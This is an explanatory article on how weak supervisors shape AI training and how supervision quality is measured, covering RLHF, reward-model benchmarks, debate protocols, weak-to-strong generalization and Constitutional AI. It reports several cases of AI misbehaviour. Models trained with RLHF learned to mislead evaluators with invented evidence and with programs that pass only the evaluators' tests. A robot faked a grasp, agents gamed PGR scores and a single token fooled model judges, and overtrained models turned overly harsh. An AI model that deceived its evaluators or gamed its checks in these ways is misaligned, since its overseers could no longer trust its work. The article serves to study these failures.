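# Improving weak supervisors of AI systems and measuring the progress

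## How training depends on a supervisor, and what makes one weak

Developers first train a modern AI model to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In later stages they adjust the model to do what people want, which requires judgements of its outputs, such as which of two answers is better or whether a program works. The supervisor is the source of these judgements, and may be a person, another model, or the two working together. A supervisor is weak when it is less able at the task than the model it supervises, so that its judgements are often wrong. Researchers try to strengthen weak supervisors or to train good models from poor judgements, and much of the work goes into finding out whether either attempt has succeeded.

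### From comparisons to a reward

The standard way to turn human judgements into training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, each of a model's outputs receives a number, called a reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. A helpful answer has no such score, and training involves far too many outputs for people to rate them all. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict human judgements. Their supervisors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip. The reward model learned from these choices to score clips, and reinforcement learning trained the agent to get higher scores. The supervisors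 kept comparing new clips during training, which corrected the reward model as the agent's behaviour changed. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work, describes a simulated robot that learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, used the same idea for text. Contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learned from the 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons in each ranking. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to increase the model's reward, minus a penalty that grew as its output probabilities moved away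 from those it had before this step. Without a constraint like this, the model can drift towards outputs that the reward model scores highly but people would not like.

Both papers fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, a rule from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. If the reward model gives output A the score r_A and output B the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

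If r_A = 2 and r_B = 1, the difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a supervisor will choose A in about 73 of 100 comparisons. If supervisors actually choose A 90 times in 100, fitting widens the difference to about 2.2. Only the difference affects the prediction, as in chess, where the gap between two players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. To correct for carelessness, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the supervisor answers at random, so the predicted probability never rises above 95%.

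If the supervisor chooses A, the reward model learns to favor A, whether or not A is the better output. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities: whether an output is correct, whether a human evaluator approves it, and the reward it receives in training. Reinforcement learning raises the reward, and correctness rises with it only to the extent that the reward tracks evaluators' approval and their approval tracks correctness.

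### Ways of being weak

The most obvious weakness is lack of knowledge. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. A person could not reliably tell whether the code is safe to run or does what the user wanted.

A supervisor who has the knowledge may still lack time. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that supervision breaks down when an AI agent acts faster than a person can review its work. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators had three minutes to choose the right one of two answers to a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. In a pilot, evaluators checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. Even before any reinforcement learning, evaluators misjudged 31% of the programs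 and over 40% of the answers, where guessing would have misjudged half.

Bias is a different problem because more time does not necessarily fix it. Several earlier studies that Wen and colleagues cite found that people tend to approve flawed responses that sound assertive, flatter them, or run long. A reward model trained on these approvals gives higher scores to assertive and long responses.

Finally, the model's outputs can mislead the supervisor, and training can make them more misleading without anyone intending it. OpenAI reported an early case in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera. On video this looked like a grasp, and the evaluators approved it. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick lines to the scene that made depth visible, but there is no similarly easy fix for text. In the experiment of Wen and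 colleagues, reinforcement learning raised human approval by 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points on the reading questions and by 14.3 points on the programs, while correctness barely changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of its wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model fitted to judgements of the same task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one fitted to general chatbot preferences. After training, the model's outputs supported wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and its faulty programs still passed the evaluators' own tests.

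The models were small, with seven billion parameters, and the evaluators worked under time pressure. For the programming task, the researchers had no reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which encourages programs that pass only simple tests. The size of the effect is therefore weak evidence about current systems. But the mechanism needs only a gap between what evaluators approve and what is correct. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this gap is wide in the kind of work that developers now hope to hand to AI agents, such as judging what an experimental result implies for a model's safety.

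### Random and systematic errors

The harm a weak supervisor does depends on more than how many mistakes it makes. Suppose two supervisors each compare the same 1,000 pairs of answers to factual questions, where each pair has one correct answer and one wrong answer. In 200 of the pairs, the wrong answer contains an invented quotation that makes it look well sourced. Both supervisors label 800 pairs correctly, but the first mislabels a random fifth of each kind of pair, while the second mislabels all 200 pairs with an invented quotation.

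| Supervisor | 800 plain pairs | 200 pairs with an invented quotation | Accuracy of the labels | Accuracy of the fitted reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips at random | 640 right, 160 wrong | 160 right, 40 wrong | 80% | 100% |
| Falls for quotations | 800 right, 0 wrong | 0 right, 200 wrong | 80% | 80% |

The last column assumes a reward model that can recognise both correctness and quotations but cannot memorise individual pairs. With random slips, the correct answer wins four comparisons out of five, whether or not there is a quotation. The Bradley–Terry formula therefore always gives the correct answer a reward ln 4 (about 1.4) higher. The reward model ranks every pair correctly, even though a fifth of its labels were wrong. With the gullible supervisor, it learns that an invented quotation beats a correct answer, and more labels from the same person would repeat the same error.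 Reinforcement learning can then spread the error, because a model can put a quotation into every answer it writes, even though quotations appeared in only a fifth of the training pairs.

Experiments with real reward models confirm that random errors in the labels matter little. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced part of the training labels with random ones and scored the resulting models on RewardBench, a test set of preference pairs on which guessing gets 0.5. The score was 0.804 with a quarter of the labels random, close to that of a model trained without noise. It was 0.757 with half random and 0.722 with three quarters, and fell to 0.532 only when all the labels were random. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) also found that randomly flipping labels, up to a point, left accuracy largely intact but made the reward models' predicted probabilities less confident. Similarly, in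 the invented example, random slips in a fifth of the labels leave the model favoring the correct answer, but with a predicted preference of only 80%.

Burns and colleagues compared the two kinds of error while holding the accuracy of the labels fixed. They trained simple linear classifiers on the internal features that a mid-sized language model computes for a set of science questions. The weak supervisor used only some of the features and the student (the model that learns from the supervisor's labels) used all of them, so the student could reproduce every mistake its supervisor made. It reproduced most of them and ended up not much more accurate than the supervisor. The researchers then started from the correct answers and flipped labels at random until their accuracy matched the weak supervisor's. A student trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels themselves.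 When the researchers instead added random flips to the weak supervisor's own labels, the student reached roughly the supervisor's original accuracy, because training had removed the added noise but kept the supervisor's mistakes.

Human errors lie somewhere between these extremes, but it is hard to say where. The contractors who labelled comparisons for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group 77.3%. Disagreement on about a quarter of the pairs shows that labellers make errors, or at least differ in taste, but not which kind of errors they make. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, because two people misled by the same quotation will agree. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that noise in real preference data depends on the example, with more disagreement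 on complex or ambiguous prompts, and that reward models memorise erroneous patterns which reinforcement learning then amplifies. If that is right, the reassuring results with random flips are weak evidence about hard tasks, where errors are concentrated.

### Two responses, and the term "scalable oversight"

One response to a weak supervisor is to help it. Another model can critique an output, two models can argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, or the task can be split into parts small enough for the supervisor to check. These methods rely on some convenient structure in the task. Burns and colleagues mention two examples, tasks that split into simpler ones and tasks in which checking an answer is easier than producing it. Without such structure, the help may be of little use, and the helper is usually a model whose advice can be wrong. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* considers it premature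 to rank these methods for agents in production, partly because open-ended work often lacks steps that anyone can verify one at a time.

The other response leaves the labels as they are and relies on the student to generalise beyond them. The argument for it is that a model able to write complicated code probably also represents, somewhere in its network, whether the code does what the user asked. The labels then need only draw out knowledge the model already has, rather than teach it a new skill. But training rewards the student for reproducing its labels, mistakes included, so the result depends largely on whether the truth or the supervisor's habits are the easier pattern to learn. A model trained on a great deal of human writing may learn human habits very easily. Developers can also combine the two responses by training a student to go beyond labels that a supervisor produced with help.

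The literature discusses much of this under the name "scalable oversight", whose meaning has shifted. The term comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which considered supervisors who are competent but have too little time to check everything. Its example was an office-cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but keep stray phones. A user could judge the robot's work by inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training example, so training has to rely on signals that are easy to check, such as visible dirt on the floor. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used the term for supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires, where more time for inspections would not be enough. This later meaning has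 prevailed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes techniques that let less capable systems oversee more capable ones, and its list of open problems includes how to keep oversight reliable when human errors are systemic. Some writers reserve the term for methods that help the supervisor, and treat generalisation as the alternative. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using scalable oversight protocols in production.

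### Testing a method when nobody knows the answers

To test whether a method works, researchers need reference labels, which are answers they trust as correct, keep from the supervisor, and use only to score the result. No such labels exist for the tasks that motivate the research, because anyone who could reliably provide them could do the supervising. Bowman and colleagues add that AI systems do not yet broadly exceed human abilities, so the methods are both cumbersome and unnecessary on many ordinary tasks.

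Researchers therefore create artificial situations in which the supervisor is weak but somebody else knows the answer. Bowman and colleagues had non-experts work with an unreliable model on questions whose answers were already known. This design is called sandwiching, because the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than the experts who check the outcome. A time limit can also weaken supervisors who would otherwise do well. Burns and colleagues replaced the human supervisor with a small model and trained a much larger one on its labels, which let them calculate how much of the performance gap between the two the larger model had closed.

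Such substitutes are useful only to the extent that they resemble the real case, and Burns and colleagues identify two ways theirs falls short. A small model's mistakes may be harder for a student to imitate than human mistakes will be for a future model. Their students had also been trained on human text that contained good performance on the test tasks, which may have made the knowledge unusually easy to bring out. Human text would contain no such examples for knowledge beyond the human level.

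Reference labels also cause a problem, because researchers who can check a method's score can keep adjusting the method until the score is good. Nobody will be able to check scores this way in the situation that matters. Bowman and colleagues therefore aimed for methods that succeed at the first attempt, without any feedback from experts. Burns and colleagues checked their results against the correct answers many times while developing their methods. As a partial safeguard, they held back their largest model and about half of their language tasks throughout the project.

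## How supervision quality is measured

### Accuracy and the gain from help

The simplest measure of a supervisor is its accuracy, the share of its judgements that match the reference labels. Accuracy has to be compared with the score from guessing, which is 50% when the supervisor picks between two answers and 25% when it picks among four. An accuracy of 55% is therefore barely better than chance in the first case and fairly good in the second. Accuracy also depends on which cases the researchers include. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) proposes a scheme in which a cheap auditing model flags answers as probably wrong, and an expensive judge reviews every flagged answer plus a random sample of the others. The judge's accuracy on this unusual mix can differ from its accuracy on answers in general.

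Researchers test whether a method helps by comparing the supervisor's accuracy with and without it. Suppose a person answers 60% of some hard questions correctly alone and 75% after talking to an AI assistant. If the assistant gets 80% on its own, the person would have done better by copying its answers. Researchers can then tell from the gain that the assistant knew more than the person, but not whether the person could catch its mistakes.

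*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this objection with an extreme, imaginary protocol called OpenTrust. (A protocol here is a fixed procedure by which a judge hears from one or more AI agents before deciding.) In OpenTrust, the agent picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to argue for on grade-school maths problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. A judge under OpenTrust would therefore score above 90% without supervising the agent at all, which is higher than a weak judge is likely to score under a protocol with real checks.

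Sudhir and colleagues also object to the usual baselines. In some debate experiments, the agents have read a passage that the judge has not, so a judge working alone does badly because it lacks the passage, whether or not debate helps. Earlier researchers therefore compared debate with consultancy, in which a single agent argues for a randomly assigned answer. Half the time, the judge in a consultancy hears only the case for the wrong answer. Judges do better when they hear both sides, which is useful to know, but this comparison can't rank debate against other protocols. Sudhir and colleagues conclude that judge accuracy does not generalize from one protocol to another, because it depends on how much information each protocol gives the judge and which side the agents take.

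### Agent score difference

Their alternative is to measure what the protocol would teach the agent. If training rewards an agent for convincing the judge, the important quantity is how much more reward it gets for arguing for the truth than for arguing for a falsehood. The agent score difference (ASD) of a question with one true and one false answer is

ASD = log p_true − log p_false,

where p_true is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the agent has argued for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the agent has argued for that instead. The two come from separate runs and need not add up to one. Suppose the judge ends up 80% sure of the true answer when the agent defends it, and 60% sure of the false answer when the agent defends that one. The ASD is then log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. Under OpenTrust the judge fully believes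 the agent in both cases, so the ASD is zero, which is the right score for a protocol that gives an agent no reason to be honest.

Sudhir and colleagues tested the measure on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, for which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written plausible wrong answers. The judge was GPT-4o mini. The agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The researchers replaced the logarithms with Brier scores, which are based on squared errors, to avoid infinite values when a probability is zero. This version of the ASD runs from −2 to 2.

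| Protocol | What the judge gets | Average ASD |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | Arguments for both answers | 1.366 to 1.423 |
| Naive judge | The question and the two answers only | 1.235 |
| Propaganda | One argument for one answer | 1.229 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | One agent, which the judge can question | 0.283 to 0.367 |

"Propaganda" represents ordinary RLHF, where a person reads an output and rates it. It gave agents no more reason to be truthful than a judge who ignored them and relied on its own opinion. Consultancy did far worse than either, and Sudhir and colleagues suspect that talking with the agent made the judge easier to manipulate.

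Debate ranked first, but by a modest margin. For the naive judge, and for debates in which both sides argue at the same time, p_true and p_false add up to one, so the ASD can be converted into the average probability that the judge gave the correct answer. This is about 81% for the naive judge and 85% to 86% after a simultaneous debate. Because the test used 100 easy questions and a single judge, a difference of this size serves more to demonstrate the measure than to establish anything about debate.

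Sudhir and colleagues also examined whether the incentive to be truthful would last as agents improve. They defined an expected agent score, which is an agent's success in persuading the judge, averaged over the sides it is likely to take. In debate, agents with higher expected scores also had a larger ASD. But five agents are too few to establish a trend, especially since four of them are two models, each with and without a calculator.

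ASD's inventors acknowledge a deeper limitation, which is that the lying agents were ordinary models instructed to argue for the wrong answer. A model that had learned to deceive through training might lie more skilfully, and the ASD measured beforehand would then be too high. An average can also hide a rare but damaging case, such as one piece of vulnerable code that lets a model escape control, so the inventors suggest looking at a protocol's worst ASD as well.

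### Calibration

Accuracy treats a hesitant mistake and a confident one alike. In the experiment of Bowman and colleagues, participants entered a confidence along with each answer, which makes it possible to check whether the confidence was justified. A supervisor is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% sure, and likewise at every other level. A common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies to model judges. It sorts judgements into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

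ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of judgements in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a judge makes 50 judgements at 90% confidence and gets 40 right, then makes 50 at 60% confidence and gets 30 right. Its accuracy is 80% in the first bin and 60% in the second, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.05.

A judge with a low ECE is not necessarily useful. If a judge reports 70% confidence in every judgement and is right 70% of the time, its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify which judgements need a second look. ECE is also only as reliable as the standard used to decide which judgements are correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* counts a judgement as accurate when it agrees with human raters, and by that standard a judge that shares all the raters' mistakes can be perfectly calibrated.

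When a cheap judge's confidence varies and is trustworthy, developers can let it settle the easy cases and send the doubtful ones to an expensive judge or a person. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) recommends this, but notes that language models used as judges are systematically overconfident. A standard correction, temperature scaling, divides the judge's raw scores by a constant chosen on a separate set of labelled cases. This lowers an overconfident judge's confidence without changing which answer it scores highest, so it can't fix a wrong verdict. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) goes further and uses a small set of trusted labels to learn how a cheap judge's scores correspond to real outcomes. It warns that without such a step, the judge can rank the systems it compares in the wrong order.

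Calibration matters for training too. A Bradley–Terry reward model learns only differences between answers to the same prompt, so a score of 3 on one prompt can't be compared with a score of 2 on another. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues for rewards that give the probability that an answer is correct, which would be comparable across prompts and could express uncertainty. It also requires these probabilities to stay accurate while training changes the model's outputs, which is demanding. Poor calibration can also pass from a supervisor to its student. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the calibration error of a student trained on weak labels, and concludes that the weak model must be well calibrated.

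### Benchmarks for reward models

Because a reward model stands in for the supervisor during training, researchers test it separately. The first widely used benchmark, *RewardBench* (2024), consists of prompts from chat, reasoning and safety, each with a better and a worse answer. The reward model gets a point when it scores the better answer higher.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, pointed out that benchmarks of this kind often took the better answer from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could succeed by recognising the strong model's style. For most of their prompts, they generated both answers with GPT-4o and made sure one contained an error. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct answer that described Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same answer with "superposition" changed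 to "entanglement", which makes it wrong, and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer.

Each answer in RM-Bench comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons. In the easy ones, the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in the normal ones the styles match, and in the hard ones the wrong answer is more elaborate. The reward model with the best overall average, 70.1%, scored 89.0% on the easy comparisons, 74.7% on the normal ones and 46.6% on the hard ones, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. On hard maths comparisons it scored 28.4%. Another model scored 57.5% on easy comparisons and 69.4% on hard ones, so it apparently scored plainer answers higher. The average doesn't show either bias, and reinforcement learning would amplify both.

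*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) pairs each correct answer with three wrong ones, which lowers the chance score to 25%. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. Part of that drop must come from the format, since beating three wrong answers is harder than beating one. In one group of questions, called Ties, each question has several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". On these, a reward model has to score every correct answer above every wrong one, and it gets further credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. A reward model that strongly prefers "red" to "green" would train a model to say "red" every time. The highest overall score in the 2025 results was 84.1,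 but the same reward model scored only 66.3 on questions that test whether an answer obeys a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter u.

The reference labels of such benchmarks may also be wrong. For the factuality questions, Malik and colleagues had two language models judge the answers and discarded the roughly 30% of cases on which the two disagreed. This removes many errors but keeps those that both models make, and the discarded cases were probably among the hardest. They also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text written by the model they were built from. A benchmark with answers from only one family of models would inflate the results of that family's reward models, so they used answers from 20 models.

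### From fixed answers to a trained model

Developers want reward models for training other models, so the most direct test of a reward model is to train a model with it and measure the result. Malik and colleagues did this, but first they tested reward models without any training, using best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several answers (here 16) and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score predicted the quality of the picked answers well, with a correlation of 0.87. They then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning with PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF. Every run started from the same model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training.

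| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built on Tulu 8B SFT, two preference datasets | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Built on Tulu 8B SFT, high learning rate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Tulu 8B SFT, preferences deliberately reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The last two columns average different tasks, so their values can be compared only within each column. The reward model with the highest benchmark score of the 17 was also the best at picking answers, yet training with it barely improved the model. A reward model that scored 23 points lower on the benchmark raised the trained model's score by six points. Very bad reward models gave bad results. Among the decent ones, the benchmark score mattered less than whether the reward model came from the same line of models as the model being trained and whether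 it had learned from similar prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary for RLHF but not sufficient.

A reward model's score on a fixed set of answers can mislead because training searches for answers outside that set. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 contains an odd phrase, and that the reward model gives any answer with this phrase its highest score, whatever else the answer says. This flaw lowers the reward model's benchmark score by at most 0.1 percentage points. If the reward model picks the best of 16 answers, it picks one with the phrase about 1.6% of the time. If it picks the best of 1,000, it does so 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning applies a similar selection repeatedly, and after each round the model being trained produces more of whatever was selected in the last one. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* cites findings that a single token can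 fool a model judge, and notes that the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 avoided neural reward models for reasoning partly because of such exploits.

Several groups have tried to close this gap, which *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the "proxy gap", by designing benchmarks that better predict training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse results after RLHF. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and the performance of trained models, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench, but they compared only four reward models and neither correlation was statistically significant. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The accuracy of the verdicts predicted training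 results poorly, but a score that also required sound reasoning had a correlation of 0.947 with those results on one benchmark. This may be because some verdicts are right for bad reasons that don't hold for new answers. However, researchers report a better correlation for nearly every new benchmark than for its predecessors, and the results of Malik and colleagues suggest that the correlation depends heavily on the choice of models and prompts.

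Evaluating a trained model is slower than running a benchmark. Each PPO run took two days on 16 processors, while a reward model of ordinary size takes about eight minutes on RewardBench 2. A poor result may also come from the training settings rather than the supervision. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint (saved copy of the model) from each set of runs, so if a model first improved and then learned to exploit its reward model, their figure would show only the improvement.

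### Performance gap recovered

When a weak supervisor trains a more capable student, the student's accuracy alone does not show how good the supervision was, since a capable student might do well in any case. Burns and colleagues therefore compare it with two other scores. "Weak" is the supervisor's own performance, "weak-to-strong" is that of the student trained on the supervisor's labels, and the strong ceiling is that of the same student model trained on reference labels. The performance gap recovered is

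PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 10 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that copies its supervisor exactly, including its mistakes, gets 0, and one that does as well as it would have with reference labels gets 1. Burns and colleagues used PGR to compare tasks as different as chess puzzles and ethics questions, for which raw accuracies would have been hard to compare.

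The PGR is unreliable when the gap is small, because it is calculated by dividing by the gap. With a supervisor at 76% and a ceiling at 80%, a student at 78% has a PGR of 0.5 and a student at 79% has 0.75, so an error of one point in the student's score moves the PGR by 0.25. On a test of 500 questions, a score near 78% has a standard error of nearly two points. Moving the student's score down or up by one standard error gives a PGR of about 0 or almost 1, before counting errors in the supervisor's and ceiling's scores. EleutherAI, an open research group that repeated the experiment with smaller public models, left out four of 25 datasets because all three models were almost perfect on them, and the ratio is meaningless with hardly any gap.

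When the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model's ceiling is small, a gain of a few points can greatly change the performance gap recovered (PGR). *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a method that raised the accuracy of Llama 3 70B on GSM8K by 6.3 points, from 75.2% to 81.5%. The PGR rose from 7% to 120%, which implies that the whole gap was only about 5.6 points.

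A PGR above 100% means that the student beat its "ceiling". The ceiling is only the accuracy that one training run on reference labels achieved, and that run may not have brought out everything the model can do. In the first example, if poor training had left the ceiling at 75% instead of 80%, the same student would have had a PGR of 10/15, or 0.67, with no improvement in the supervision. Researchers who put less effort into training the ceiling than into their own method will overstate how well the method works. Reporting all three accuracies next to the PGR lets readers notice a low ceiling.

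PGR also doesn't show which errors remain. For example, a supervisor might answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. One student keeps all 600 correct answers and fixes 100 of the supervisor's mistakes. Another fixes 300 mistakes but gets 200 questions wrong that the supervisor had right. Both score 70% and have the same PGR, although the second differs much more from its supervisor. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) describes a similar problem in attempts to undo the effect of a model having seen test questions in training. If the correction leaves scores too high on half the questions and too low by the same amount on the other half, the average looks fully repaired even though every question's score is still wrong. Comparing answers question by question avoids this problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) makes a related comparison between supervisors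 and students. It measures how similar the two models are before training and tests whether that similarity predicts the student's gain.

When the student is a reward model, a high PGR does not show how well the reward model will work in training. Burns and colleagues measured the accuracy of such students but did not use them for reinforcement learning, so the problem of fixed answers also applies to their results.

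### Test sets that become tuning sets

All these measures become less reliable with repeated use. Suppose researchers try 20 equally good variants of a method on the same 500 questions. If each variant's true accuracy is 80% and their mistakes are unrelated, chance will make the best-scoring one look about 3.3 points better than it is. If the gap is four points, that error adds about 0.8 to the PGR. This can happen without any cheating, because picking the variant with the best score uses the questions to tune the method, so they can no longer give an unbiased test of it.

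Public benchmarks face the same pressure from everyone who uses them. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the original RewardBench and on their new version agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own models, which they had not tuned to the benchmark. They take this as a possible sign that developers had been optimising for the original. The pressure grows when AI agents do the searching, and agents assigned to raise a PGR score have gamed it.

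The usual safeguard is to hold some questions back for a final test. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which improves model judges' instructions by trial and error, used 500 cases from RewardBench 2 for the trials and kept the other 1,263 suitable cases for the final test. That test still needs reference labels, and EleutherAI argues that people supervising a more capable model will need some equivalent to verify that the model generalised as intended.

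## Training comparisons between AI feedback and human labels

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and a developer who changes the goal of training may have to collect them again. With AI feedback, a model supplies the judgements instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the field, describes this as replacing the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B with the probability that a model does. The outcome depends on how closely the two probabilities match and on how any difference between them affects training.

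In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the labeller can be stronger than the student, equal to it, or weaker. People who supervise a model more capable than themselves are like the weaker labeller. Most experiments use a labeller at least as strong as the student, so their results may not apply to weak supervision.

### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced RLAIF in *Constitutional AI*. They started with an assistant trained with RLHF to be helpful but not to avoid harm, and tried to make it harmless without any human labels of harmful outputs. Human guidance came from 16 short written principles, which they called a constitution, and a few worked examples in the prompts.

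The process has a supervised stage and a reinforcement learning stage. In the supervised stage, the researchers gave the assistant requests designed to provoke harmful answers. For example, when asked for help hacking a neighbour's wifi, it recommended a made-up app. The researchers then asked the model what was harmful in its answer, and it wrote that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. Next they told it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and it advised against the hacking. They ran four rounds of critique and revision for each of 182,831 requests, using a randomly drawn principle in each round. People wrote 42,496 of the requests and a model wrote the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

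The critiques turned out to be less important than the revisions. Many were inaccurate or overstated, and large models revised their answers about equally well when the researchers skipped the critique. Only small models clearly benefited from it. The researchers kept the critiques mainly because they make the model's reasoning visible. (Critiques that help a human supervisor are a separate matter, with their own trials.)

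In the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each request. A second language model, the feedback model, receives the conversation, a principle, and the answers marked (A) and (B). One principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers measure the feedback model's preference by the probabilities it gives to "(A)" and "(B)" as the next piece of text.

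Suppose the log probabilities are −1.2 for (A) and −2.6 for (B), which correspond to probabilities of about 0.30 and 0.07. Rescaled to add up to one, they become 0.80 and 0.20. The preference model, Anthropic's name for the reward model, then learns to predict that A wins 80% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it does so when

r_A − r_B = ln(0.80 / 0.20) ≈ 1.4,

which is also the difference between the two log probabilities. A hard label that simply declared A the winner would keep pushing the two rewards further apart. Bai and colleagues got much better results with the graded labels, probably because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

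They also let the feedback model reason in writing before it chose. This made its choices more accurate on test questions but also more extreme, because written reasoning usually settles on one answer, with a probability close to 0 or 1. Models trained on these labels gave more extreme responses, so the researchers limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. With this limit, a 98% preference for one response becomes 60%, and the corresponding reward difference shrinks from 3.9 to 0.4.

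The preference model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so AI feedback replaced only the human labels for harmlessness. Crowdworkers who compared models in conversation found that, at a given level of helpfulness, the model trained with AI feedback was more harmless than the ones trained entirely on human labels.

This comparison favors AI feedback for a reason unrelated to the quality of its judgements. The crowdworkers who produced the older human labels had chosen the more harmless answer, and often rewarded flat refusals. For the new test, the researchers told evaluators to prefer an answer that explained its objection when both answers were equally harmless, so the human labels reflected a different standard from the test. AI feedback still has a practical advantage, because a developer can rewrite a principle much faster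 than collect new labels. Bai and colleagues rewrote their principles when overtrained models became too harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers. This seemed to help, though they judged it only by reading samples.

### The same training with human and AI labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google made the more direct comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They trained PaLM 2 XS, the smallest PaLM 2 language model, on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They used nearly the same procedure with human labels as with labels from the much larger PaLM 2 L.

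The labelling prompt consists of instructions, optional worked examples, the text with its two candidate answers, and an ending such as "Preferred Summary=". As in Constitutional AI, the label comes from the probabilities of the two possible continuations, here "1" and "2". To elicit reasoning, the researchers first asked the labeller to explain which answer was better, then added the explanation to the prompt before computing the probabilities.

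With short instructions, PaLM 2 L agreed with human preferences on 76.1% of the summary pairs. Detailed instructions and written reasoning raised agreement to 78.0%. People agreed with each other about as often on this dataset (73% to 77%), but the researchers tested PaLM 2 L only on pairs where the human annotator had been confident. Worked examples increased agreement on harmless dialogue, but eight of them reduced agreement on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%. Averaging over 16 sampled explanations also reduced agreement, by up to five percentage points.

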